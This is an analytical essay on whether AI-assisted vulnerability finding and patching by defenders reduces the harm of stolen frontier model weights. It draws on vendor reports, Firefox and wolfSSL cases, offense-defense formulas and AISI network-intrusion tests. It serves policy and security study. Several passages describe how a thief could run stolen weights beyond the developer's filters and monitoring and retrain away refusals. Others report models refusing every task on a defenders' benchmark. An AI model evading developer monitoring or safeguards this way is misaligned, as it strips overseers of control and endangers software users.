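# Whether defenders' use of AI to find and fix software flaws limits the value of stolen model weights

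## How AI models find software flaws, and what a thief of the weights would gain

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in a program that an attacker can use to do something the program's owner did not allow, such as reading private files or taking over a machine. Security researchers have looked for these errors for decades by reading code and running automated tools on it. Since 2024 they have also used large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and in 2026 the best models began finding thousands of serious flaws.

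Defenders want the resulting list so that they can repair the flaws, and attackers want it so that they can break in. The model's ability to produce the list comes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights are stored as computer files, and developers guard them because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer. But a flaw-finding model is worth stealing only while there are flaws left to find. If defenders have already run the same model, or a similar one, and repaired the flaws it found, the thief has fewer flaws to exploit. How many fewer depends on what happens to each flaw after someone finds it.

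### The life of a flaw

One example from 2026 is a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library (code that anyone may read and build into a product) that billions of devices use. A programmer introduced the error, it reached users in a release, and it stayed there until an AI model found it. A flaw with no available fix is called a zero-day, whether nobody has noticed it or an attacker is quietly using it. Flaws can remain zero-days for a long time. *SoK*, a survey of AI flaw-finding (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), reports a sharp rise this year in disclosures of severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more.

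Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found the wolfSSL flaw. Anthropic ran the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Work on that scale needs a harness, a program around the model that maps the code, sets many copies of the model to search it, sorts their findings and writes reports.

The model returns a list of candidate flaws. Older tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program many odd inputs until something breaks, also produce long lists, and human experts have had to weed out the false alarms. The usual proof that a candidate is real is an input that triggers the flaw, or a full exploit, which is a working program or input that takes advantage of it. For wolfSSL, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites, such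 as a bank's.

Anthropic had people check some of the model's findings, and the model was usually right that a flaw existed but less reliable about its severity. The scan produced 23,019 candidates, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of those. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were in fact high or critical in severity.

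Someone then has to report the flaw to the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the software. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder does this privately and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline, commonly 90 days. The maintainer checks the report, then writes, tests and releases a fix. The period of secrecy while the maintainer prepares the fix is called an embargo. If the fix arrives early, Anthropic waits about 45 more days before publishing so that users have time to update.

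Once a fix is released, the zero-day becomes an N-day, a vulnerability whose fix is public but not yet installed everywhere. Attackers can study the fix, so an N-day may be easier to exploit than the zero-day was. Each machine stays vulnerable until the fix is installed on it, and the delay between release and installation is called the patch adoption lag. Anthropic describes the wolfSSL flaw as patched, which means that a fix exists, but many of those billions of devices may not have installed it yet.

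A thief with a capable model could therefore exploit flaws that defenders missed, flaws they found but have not yet fixed, and flaws that remain on machines where nobody has installed the fix.

### Running a copy and using a service

Most people use a model without having its weights, by sending requests to a service that runs the model on the developer's computers. The developer decides who may have an account, screens requests, watches for misuse and can cut a customer off. A restricted model is available only to approved users in this way, whereas an open-weight model has published weights that anyone can download and run. Someone who stole a restricted model's weights could run it privately without these controls, much like an open-weight model.

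OpenAI's practice gives an idea of how much a service can hold back. The company screens cybersecurity requests to its production models with what it calls system-level safeguards. Such screening also blocks defenders across the industry, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates. OpenAI responded by expanding Daybreak, its access programme for defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, without the system-level cyber guardrails. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security work and requires separate approval.

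ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports OpenAI's own tests of two models on a benchmark called RemoteExploitBench. The specialist model GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra, a strong general model that the testers reached through Daybreak Blue, refused every one. Because Astra refused, its score of zero doesn't measure what its weights could do with the refusals removed.

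A thief would escape the screening and monitoring that run on the developer's servers. The stolen copy would keep any refusals the developer had trained into the model, but the thief could weaken them with further training. However, the thief would have to pay for hardware and would not get the developer's later, better versions. The harness is a separate program, so it may not be among the stolen files. In their ratings, Lbath and colleagues class a public model inside a private harness as private, because an outsider with only the model does not have the system that produced the result.

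### What changed in 2026

AI systems could find software flaws unattended before the models that made this ability famous existed. According to a chronology by Lbath and colleagues, LLMs in 2024 mostly carried out single steps in procedures that people had designed. By mid-2025, agents (LLM-based systems that plan and run a whole task themselves) could find and confirm flaws in a given program without human help, and by October 2025 they could also write fixes.

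Claude Mythos Preview went further, finding flaws even in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They use the model through Anthropic's service or the large cloud platforms, so an ordinary partner can use the model but has no copy of its weights. In its May update, Anthropic said it had withheld the model from the public because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop misuse of such a model. It also expected many other companies to develop equally capable models soon.

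Open-weight models were already becoming able to find and exploit software flaws. In April, Chrome's developers confirmed flaws that an agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 had reported. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM 5.3, which produced working exploits on a benchmark of browser flaws at a rate close to Mythos Preview's.

OpenAI's models moved up the company's own danger scale over the same months. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had "Critical" cyber capability, the top level of its Preparedness Framework for rating dangerous abilities. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that a model can reach that level when it can independently discover unknown vulnerabilities and develop exploits against hardened real-world systems. In September OpenAI confirmed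 the rating but still released GPT-6 Astra broadly. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* described the released version as limited to defensive tasks, with exploit writing blocked.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to selected customers of Daybreak Red. OpenAI says the model developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. GPT-5.6 Sol had developed 166 with the same testing system. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. These figures are OpenAI's own and cover only the Linux kernel.

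On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol to ordinary paying subscribers and software developers (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Both have the Critical cyber rating, and OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters because of this, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). A version for everyday chat, dated 23 November, has the same rating.

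GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input, against $25 for Mythos Preview in April. Companies don't share OpenAI's rating scale, so none of this proves that Sol equals Mythos Preview at finding flaws. But the approach to containment has changed. In April Anthropic withheld a whole model from the public. By late November OpenAI was selling models with its highest cyber rating to any subscriber and relying on filters between the customer and the model. A thief who had the weights could run the model without those filters.

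### What the public records show

The broadest evidence so far on how these models have affected software comes from a November 2026 preprint by Lbath and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland. It has not yet passed peer review.

Half of the paper maps what AI systems can do at four tasks: finding a flaw, confirming it, fixing it and checking the fix. To build the map, the researchers gathered 53,057 sources, from academic papers to maintainers' blog posts, and used AI agents to search and read them. For each task, the map gives the date when a system first reached each level of autonomy, who could use that system, and how often its results were right. Direct evidence from real software supports 85 of the map's 128 dated steps, and the rest come from benchmarks or inference.

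Software did most of the reading, so the human checks matter. In a first trial, two authors rated 16 cells of the map and agreed with the AI pipeline on only 10. They then spelled out their scoring rules, had the pipeline rescore everything, and reviewed each step against its sources. This time they agreed with the pipeline's autonomy level for 107 of the 119 steps they kept. That is a respectable result, but reviewing someone else's rating is an easier test than producing one's own. A more basic limit is that the study measures precision, the share of reported flaws that prove real. Nobody knows how many flaws a system overlooked in real software, and those are the flaws a thief would hope to find.

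The other half of the study uses public records, mainly the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a catalogue in which each disclosed flaw has its own number (the wolfSSL flaw is CVE-2026-5194). Software makers, open-source projects and third parties such as bug bounty programmes issue the entries, which can include the type of error, a severity score and a credit to the finder. The researchers used the list as it stood on 31 October 2026, with 304,028 entries since 2018.

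The number of entries rose from 39,638 in January to October 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026, about 2.3 times as many. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October.

The entries do not show whether AI accounts for the whole difference. Those that credit an AI system rose from 268 in 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, but they still made up only 2.4 to 2.8% of all entries in any quarter. The true share of flaws found with AI is surely higher, because only 43% of this year's entries name a finder, and the credit usually goes to a person or team, who may not mention the software they used.

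Indirect evidence comes from the entries that software makers and projects issue for flaws in their own code. These rose by a factor of 2.8 in 2026, after growing by a factor of at most 1.3 in any year from 2019 to 2025. Third-party entries rose by a factor of only 1.6. Software makers already had their own source code, so a better way of searching it is a natural explanation for the larger rise, and Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained most from AI so far. That inference is tentative, because six issuers account for two thirds of the total rise, and a change of habit at a few of them could change the count. Disclosures also trail discoveries, since finders hold details back until a fix exists, and the list omits flaws that somebody found and kept secret.

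### A stolen model's power, and the difference theft makes

Arguments about stolen weights often fail to separate two questions: how much a stolen model could still do after defenders have fixed flaws, and how much of that the thief could not have done without stealing it. The thief could instead use an open-weight model, open an account on a commercial service under a false name, or rely on skilled people.

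Suppose a stolen model would find 100 flaws in a firm's software. Defenders have fixed 60 of them and installed the fixes, so 40 can still be exploited. If an open-weight model would find 30 of those 40, the theft gives the thief the other 10. Now suppose the defenders had fixed nothing and the open-weight model were as good as the stolen one. All 100 flaws could be exploited and the firm would be in great danger, but the theft would not have added to that danger.

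How dangerous a stolen model is and how much danger the theft adds are therefore separate questions, and evidence on one can mislead on the other. Slow repair keeps every capable model dangerous, including the stolen one. Better open-weight models reduce what the theft adds without fixing any flaws. Suppose the stolen model can find 40 flaws in a firm's software and a public model can find 30 of them. If the firm's defenders use the public model to fix those 30, the thief can still find the other 10, which is as many as the theft added before the repairs. To reduce that number, the defenders have to fix flaws that the public model misses, and for that they probably need a model about as good as the stolen one.

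## The view that defenders can find and fix the flaws first

Anthropic gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic called this "a head start" at the launch, and in its May update it described an "asymmetric advantage" for the most important defenders. The company expected rivals to catch up soon, so guarding its own weights could only delay attackers' access to such a model, and lasting protection would have to come from the repairs.

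### Who expects defenders to win

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, states this view most confidently. Its engineers scanned Firefox with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security flaws, then scanned it with an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the team said it felt "vertigo" at the length of the list, because a single such flaw would have been an emergency in 2025. But it concluded that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) credits that line to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer.

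Mozilla argues that fuzzers cover some parts of a program poorly, and that finding the flaws they miss usually takes an expert who can reason through the code. Because experts are scarce, an attacker can spend months of expert work on finding one flaw, but a defender can't put that much work into every part of a browser. Mozilla therefore used to aim only at making attacks so expensive that few could pay for them. If a model finds everything an expert can, the defender can search the whole browser, and the attacker gains much less by spending months on one flaw.

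Mozilla reports that it has found no category of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. It also reports that an elite researcher could have found every flaw the model did, and it doubts that future models will uncover kinds of flaw that people cannot understand. "The defects are finite," the team wrote. Mozilla made these judgements as an early user working closely with Anthropic, and it can't count the flaws the model missed.

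Others who lean toward this view expect a bad period first. Phil Venables, formerly Google Cloud's security chief, spoke of a "tidal wave of vulnerabilities" in the Curiouser & Curiouser podcast interview *The Former Google Cloud CISO's Take on AI*. He found the short term "quite worrying" but thought the long term "could be a good outcome", because everybody is using the same models to repair their own code. He expects attackers to have the same abilities, so his hope doesn't depend on keeping the models secret. Parisa Tabriz of Google Chrome told Newman of *WIRED* that she saw a "near-term spike" followed by "a new equilibrium", though she did not assume everything would improve. Heather Adkins, who leads security engineering at Google, was less willing to predict the outcome. She said on the podcast TechnologIST Talks that the winner would be whoever "runs faster at the software vulnerability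 problem", which for defenders includes fixing what they find.

Microsoft released fixes for a record of more than 600 flaws in July, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). Whether this surge passes depends on how far defenders can use their advantages over a thief.

### What the owner of the code can do that a thief can't

The owner of a program has access to its source code, its tests and the people who wrote it. Google gives the models that scan Chrome a knowledge base of every earlier CVE and the full history of changes to the code. It also encourages developers to write files explaining which parts of the program should trust which. A thief can get much of this information too if the software is open source. Defenders have a larger advantage with closed products, where outsiders often have only the finished program to study. Google Cloud similarly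 claims that defenders have business context about their companies' own systems that attackers lack.

Only the owner can change the official product. A list of 50 flaws gives a thief 50 possible ways in, but the owner can fix them all or redesign the program to eliminate a whole category of flaw. Chrome's team is rewriting some of its code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Mozilla has done the same but says it can't stop work to rewrite decades of older code, and Rust deals with only some types of flaw.

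Defenders also fix flaws faster in code they own. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Anthropic reports that companies using Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of the launch of its scanning tool. It attributes the speed largely to the companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers.

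The security writer Bruce Schneier writes in Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that when one defender's AI finds a flaw, the benefit can spread quickly to every user of the software, since one fix protects everyone who installs it. But one exploit may also work on every machine that lacks the fix.

Time also favours the defenders, at least in principle, because they have the model before the thief does and later get better ones, while the stolen copy stays roughly the same. Mozilla moved from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview within a few months, so someone who had stolen Opus 4.6 in February would have faced a browser repaired with a much stronger model by late April. The thief could still get better results by improving the harness or training the copy further, but the defenders can improve their harness too.

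Finally, developers can scan new code before they release it. A flaw removed at this stage never reaches users, so nobody has to install a fix and the thief has nothing to find. Anthropic expects this to make software far more secure in the end. The total number of flaws could still rise, because AI also writes code. Venables predicts fewer flaws in a given amount of software but enormously more software. If the amount of code doubled while flaws per line fell by a third, there would be a third more flaws.

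### Why more searching can help attackers first

*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the hoped-for change as a move from sparse to dense sampling of software. Skilled labour has been so scarce that people have examined only a small part of all software, and cheap AI labour lets defenders examine far more of it. The post predicts that this will eventually favour defence, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which fixes roll out too slowly.

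Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) worked out a mathematical version of this idea in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They compared finding software flaws to guarding a border. A small defending army leaves gaps, and if both armies grow a little, the invader can send more troops through them. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, further growth on both sides favours defence.

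For software, suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defenders find D. The model has three simplifying assumptions:

- What one side finds has no connection with what the other side finds.
- Nobody adds new flaws during the period.
- Each side's finds grow in proportion to its effort until no flaws remain.

Each flaw that the attacker finds then has a D/N chance of being on the defenders' list too. The attacker can keep only the others as zero-days, so the expected number is:

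A × (N − D) / N

If an attacker and defenders put equal effort into searching a program with ten flaws, and each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days, because the two sides will rarely find the same flaw. The expected number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten. The defenders' work also becomes harder to offset as they near the last flaw. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs to find only two flaws if the defenders have found five, but all ten if they have found nine.

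These figures assume that both sides improve together. A head start like Glasswing's lets defenders improve first, and the same formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose an ordinary tool finds two of the ten flaws and a strong model finds eight.

| Who has the strong model | Defenders find | Attacker finds | Attacker's expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Attacker only | 2 | 8 | 6.4 |
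| Defenders only | 8 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Both | 8 | 8 | 1.6 |

Using the model first helps the defenders a great deal. But once a thief also has it, the attacker is back to 1.6 zero-days, as many as before either side had the model. The defenders make a lasting gain only if they find nearly all the flaws, or if the flaws they find overlap with the thief's more than they would by chance.

The two sides' discoveries could plausibly overlap more when both use the same model. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that such correlation favours the defender, and they suggested that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than people do. In the extreme case, a thief's copy would find exactly the eight flaws that the defenders had already found, and the theft would yield no zero-days.

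Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They thought that in the long run it would decisively favour defence if tools let defenders find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. Their model leaves out two things that matter here, the arrival of new code and the work of writing and installing fixes. It has only a single round, and it treats a flaw as harmless to the defenders once they have found it.

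### Faster search and longer search

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume a supply that both sides can exhaust. Whether searchers come anywhere near exhausting it in practice is a question for data. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used earlier studies of how discoveries slow down. Their formula for the number of flaws found per week is:

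R = C × t^(−α)

Here t is the number of weeks spent searching, C is the initial rate of finding flaws, and α (alpha) sets how quickly that rate falls. A searcher with a low α keeps finding new flaws for a long time, which Lohn and Jackson call being more creative.

If α is above 1, the weekly finds shrink so quickly that their sum has a limit, whereas below 1 the sum keeps growing. Simple fuzzers have an α between 2 and 4, while the people who submit flaws to bug bounty programmes have a collective α of about 0.4. In the technical companion to the brief, Lohn and Jackson (2022) estimate C at 85.5 for a fuzzer and 6 for the people. With an α of 3, the formula gives the fuzzer about 43 flaws in total, nearly all within ten weeks. It gives the people roughly 100 in the first year and more than 400 over ten years, with the total still growing. The data come from different software, so the two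 totals don't measure whether fuzzers or people are better at finding flaws.

Lohn and Jackson concluded that faster tools would help defenders, who could fix all the flaws such tools can find, perhaps before the software is released. They thought more creative tools might do more harm than good, because these would keep finding new flaws for attackers to exploit and defenders to fix. Mozilla's praise of Mythos Preview therefore seems to count against its own conclusion. A model that matches the best human researchers seems more like the people in bounty programmes than like a fuzzer, and in Lohn and Jackson's figures those people show no sign of running out of flaws to find.

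Their formula doesn't settle whether defenders can stay ahead. They accept that the real number of flaws must be finite, and they had no data on models like Mythos Preview. The formula also describes only one searcher at a time. If a stolen copy finds flaws in roughly the same order as the defenders' model did, the thief will first find flaws that the defenders have already fixed. The defenders could then stay ahead without finding every flaw.

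### The race between fixes and exploits

Lohn and Jackson's other model covers the steps that Garfinkel and Dafoe left out. About 80% of flaws have a fix on the day they become public, so the model follows the other 20% or so, where defenders have no head start. About 80% of those get a fix within two months. Installation is slower, and about half of all machines still lack a given fix after 100 days. Attackers have an exploit for about half of the flaws within 50 days. The model treats the delays as independent and the spread of an exploit as immediate.

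Lohn and Jackson calculate the share of machines that attackers can break into by multiplying the chance that a machine lacks the fix by the chance that an exploit exists. The share starts low because few exploits exist, peaks at 41% after 55 days, and then falls as more machines get the fix, but it is still 8.5% after a year.

Lohn and Jackson then changed the speed of each step. Removing the delay in writing fixes lowered the peak by only about 13% and the exposure at day 100 by about 20%. Installing fixes five times faster lowered the peak by about 25% and had a much larger effect by day 100, which they call a 400% decrease. Exposure can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean it fell to about a quarter.

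The case most relevant to AI is the one in which attackers write exploits instantly and defenders write fixes instantly. In the model, 30% more machines are then exposed at day 100 than if neither side had sped up, because owners still take months to install the fixes. The figures for these delays come from studies published between 2015 and about 2020, and the delays are much shorter for products that update themselves. For other software, the result means that equal progress on both sides can leave defenders worse off.

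### What has to be true for defenders to win

This view holds only if defenders find most of the flaws that the stolen model would find. Using the same model should help them do this, but a thief may run it longer, in a different harness, or on software that no defender has scanned.

This view also depends on the number of flaws falling as defenders fix them. Mozilla sees reason for hope in Firefox's design, which people divided into separate parts so that they could reason about it. But it warns in a footnote that AI-written code could outgrow human understanding, and flaws could then multiply as fast as models find them.

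Defenders must also fix the flaws quickly, and Anthropic acknowledges that finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI can transform defence only if organisations coordinate rapid repairs, and it expects severe vulnerability until they do.

Users must then install the fixes promptly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned of a "patch wave", in which many critical updates arrive together, according to eWeek's *'Patch Wave' Warning* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders if they can make fixes and get them to users quickly. Firefox meets that condition unusually well because Mozilla has a paid security team and the browser normally updates itself. Its success is good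 evidence about software run the same way, but much weaker evidence about a library that volunteers maintain and manufacturers build into devices.

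## The view that a stolen model keeps its value because repair is slow and incomplete

Most software is harder to repair than Firefox, and the opposing view holds that a stolen model would therefore stay valuable. Defenders could run the same model first and still leave many of the flaws it finds unfixed, because writing, testing and installing fixes takes so long. Most of the arguments for this view are about software flaws, but the last is about what a model can do inside a network with weak passwords and careless settings, which no software update removes.

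### Who thinks repair is the limit

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, divide the cost of a defender's search into five parts:

C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

C_G is the cost of generating candidate flaws, C_V of checking them, C_I of showing how much harm they could do, C_R of preparing fixes and tests, and C_T of the maintainers' work in reviewing and releasing the fixes. AI models have made C_G low, but the other steps still take up experts' time.

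In the first Firefox scan, which used Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, and Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities. If an expert needs between half an hour and two hours per report and costs $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 costs between $5,600 and $56,000. The price of the scan isn't public, but Pesoli and colleagues use $5,000 to $20,000 for illustration, so checking the reports could cost more than the scan.

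Two policy organisations reached similar conclusions. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote in June 2026 that AI companies were finding flaws in open-source code faster than anyone could sort through them. By then, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported. Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, wrote, "Vulnerability discovery has stopped being the constraint."

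None of these writers concludes that stolen weights keep their value. Pesoli and colleagues don't discuss theft, and they reject apocalyptic readings of the new models. Aspen Digital argues against restricting models and wants the US government to help defenders use them. The conclusion about theft depends on a further premise, that a thief avoids most of the defender's work. The thief has to find a flaw and exploit it, but doesn't have to review a patch, test it in other people's products or persuade anyone to install it.

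Turning a flaw into a working exploit used to be expensive enough to offset much of this saving. Pesoli and colleagues stress that most flaws never become reliable exploits against a protected target. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts and got two crude browser exploits, which worked only in a test version without some of the browser's protections. But by June, according to the Atlantic Council, Mythos Preview was turning recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, at roughly $2,000 each.

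### The attacker needs only one open flaw

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) expected AI to favour attackers in the short term for two reasons, though they thought the balance might later move towards defenders. First, an attacker needs only one exploit that works, whereas defenders have to guard against every possible attack. Second, an attacker can usually try again if an AI-written exploit fails, but a bad AI-written patch can break the system it was supposed to protect. An unreliable model is therefore more useful for attack than for defence.

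The asymmetry matters most when the attacker doesn't care who the victim is. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal who wants the most profit from a large population of targets. If each attempt costs very little, such a criminal can attack 10,000 firms and break into 100 of them with a success rate of only 1%.

One flaw is often not enough to compromise a single well-built target. Anthropic said Firefox's other layers of protection would have stopped its two crude exploits. Pesoli and colleagues also cite Mozilla's logs of a later search, in which the model kept trying a type of escape that an earlier redesign had blocked. When an attack needs several flaws in sequence, defenders can stop it by fixing any one of them. Redesigns and memory-safe languages such as Rust also remove flaws that nobody has found.

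Some experimental evidence also weighs against the asymmetry. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked their opponents' machines and defended their own. When defenders had to keep their services running to score, the agents did about as well at defence as at attack. However, these were 2025 agents, and the contests left out the staged releases and software conflicts that slow real patching, both of which the study recommends adding to future tests. The results therefore cast doubt on the idea that attack is inherently easier, but they don't test the claim that defenders lose time after they have found a fix.

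### Search runs on computers and repair depends on people

A thief who doubles their hardware can search roughly twice as much code, but a maintainer can't as easily double the number of people who understand a program. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) describes the problem as a queue. If AI multiplies the number of findings by k, the capacity to repair them must grow in proportion, or the number that need action must fall. For example, a team that can fix 12 findings a week keeps up when it receives 10, but if a new model triples the findings to 30, the backlog grows by 18 a week.

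AI can also write patches, but this may help less than expected. In *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), Sistany argues that writing the patch is usually not the expensive step. Someone has to work out what else the change will affect, check that nothing breaks, adapt the fix to older versions that customers still use, and schedule a release. Then customers have to upgrade. Sistany knows of no published breakdown of costs that would settle the question. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), a review of earlier studies, supports the point about upgrades. It found that firms often have incomplete lists of their own systems, can't easily take them offline, and are unsure who is responsible for repairs.

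Sistany thinks that when defenders fix 60 of 100 flaws, as in the earlier example, the stolen model loses less than 60% of its value, because teams fix the easy flaws first. The harder ones tend to lie in a system's basic design, for instance where one service trusts another that it shouldn't, and these are often the most useful to an attacker. He admits there are exceptions, such as a memory error in code that reads untrusted files, which is usually easy to fix but valuable to attackers.

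He also warns that a company's list of confirmed but unfixed flaws is itself worth stealing. Someone has already found, checked and rated everything on it. This makes the weights a less attractive target, since a thief with the list would have many of the model's best findings for that company without needing the model or the hardware to run it.

The best evidence for the defenders comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which compared the companies that got early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology companies that couldn't get it. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese companies, and took no longer to fix reported flaws. If a shortage of people limited how fast these companies could fix flaws, fixes should have slowed down.

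Mosk also looked at attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the early-access companies' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by about 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese companies, and the chance that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70%. However, the number of exploited flaws did not change. If disclosures double while that number stays the same, the share falls by half. The study therefore shows that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but it doesn't show that attacks fell.

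Mosk's study also can't show what would happen after a theft. The companies had the model when most attackers probably had nothing as good, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes. His sample consists mainly of very large companies that repair their own products. Outside maintainers do worse. Lbath and colleagues found that they fixed only 5 to 26% of the reports that finders sent them in bulk, a range that dates from before LLMs. Limited human attention therefore seems to constrain repair much more in volunteer projects than in large software companies.

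### Software that nobody repairs, and searches that nobody sees

Guo and colleagues note that many old systems stay vulnerable permanently because their makers have stopped supporting them or their owners can't update them. Schneier writes on Schneier on Security that he expects attackers to concentrate on such software if defenders can find its flaws but can't reliably patch them.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that custom and niche programs are also at risk. These used to be safe mainly because they weren't worth an expert's time. Writing an exploit takes about the same amount of work whether ten firms or ten million people use the program, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. A model that writes exploits with little human effort makes less popular programs worth attacking too. Defenders have tended to scan important and popular software first, so a thief can look for flaws in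 the programs they haven't reached.

Honest flaw-hunters have already moved to code that Mythos Preview had not searched. Mosk tracked outside researchers who had previously reported flaws only in the early-access companies' products. After the launch, they reported 57% fewer flaws in those products and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Criminals have the same reason to move, but they don't report the flaws they find.

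A thief can also search for flaws in secret, because the developer can't monitor a stolen copy. Defenders don't learn which programs the thief is studying, so they can't prioritize them. The search can continue as long as the thief can pay for electricity and keep the machines running.

These arguments support the claim that a stolen model would remain dangerous. They are less useful for judging how much the theft adds, because a weaker model is most likely to be good enough when the software has been neglected. The weights should add the most value against software that is hard to search for flaws and that defenders have largely neglected, such as specialised industrial products.

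Defenders can still protect a system they can't repair by disconnecting it from the internet, putting it behind other controls or replacing it. Pesoli and colleagues propose that companies that depend on understaffed open-source projects should search for flaws themselves, and send maintainers checked findings with tests and candidate patches. This would move much of the work to organisations with the resources to do it, although the maintainers would still have to review the fixes.

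### What a patch cannot remove

Attackers often break in without exploiting a software flaw. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 22% of breaches began with the abuse of passwords or other credentials, 20% with an exploited vulnerability and 16% with phishing. The Atlantic Council describes attacks in September 2025 and June 2026 that spread through the accounts and systems open-source projects use to publish their code, without relying on flaws in the code. A company that has patched all its software can still have a weak password, an administrator account with too many permissions or a server that is open to the wrong people.

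A capable model can help an attacker use such weaknesses. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents that have entered a network to study it, work out which data are valuable and adapt to the victim, which used to be too expensive for ordinary targets. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured part of this ability on simulated company networks. In May 2026 it reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one such network in six of ten attempts and another in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

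AISI then built a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the goal. The model had to take administrative control of a fictional company's research systems, starting without a login. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

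AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result is closer to what a thief could do than to what a customer could. But other conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion. The machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. A set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. One of Windows' built-in protections was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

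The models did original research on the network's software and devised new techniques, so the updates the network lacked might have blocked some of their routes. Zero Energy is strong evidence that a model can find its own way through a carefully secured network, but weaker evidence that patching would have made no difference.

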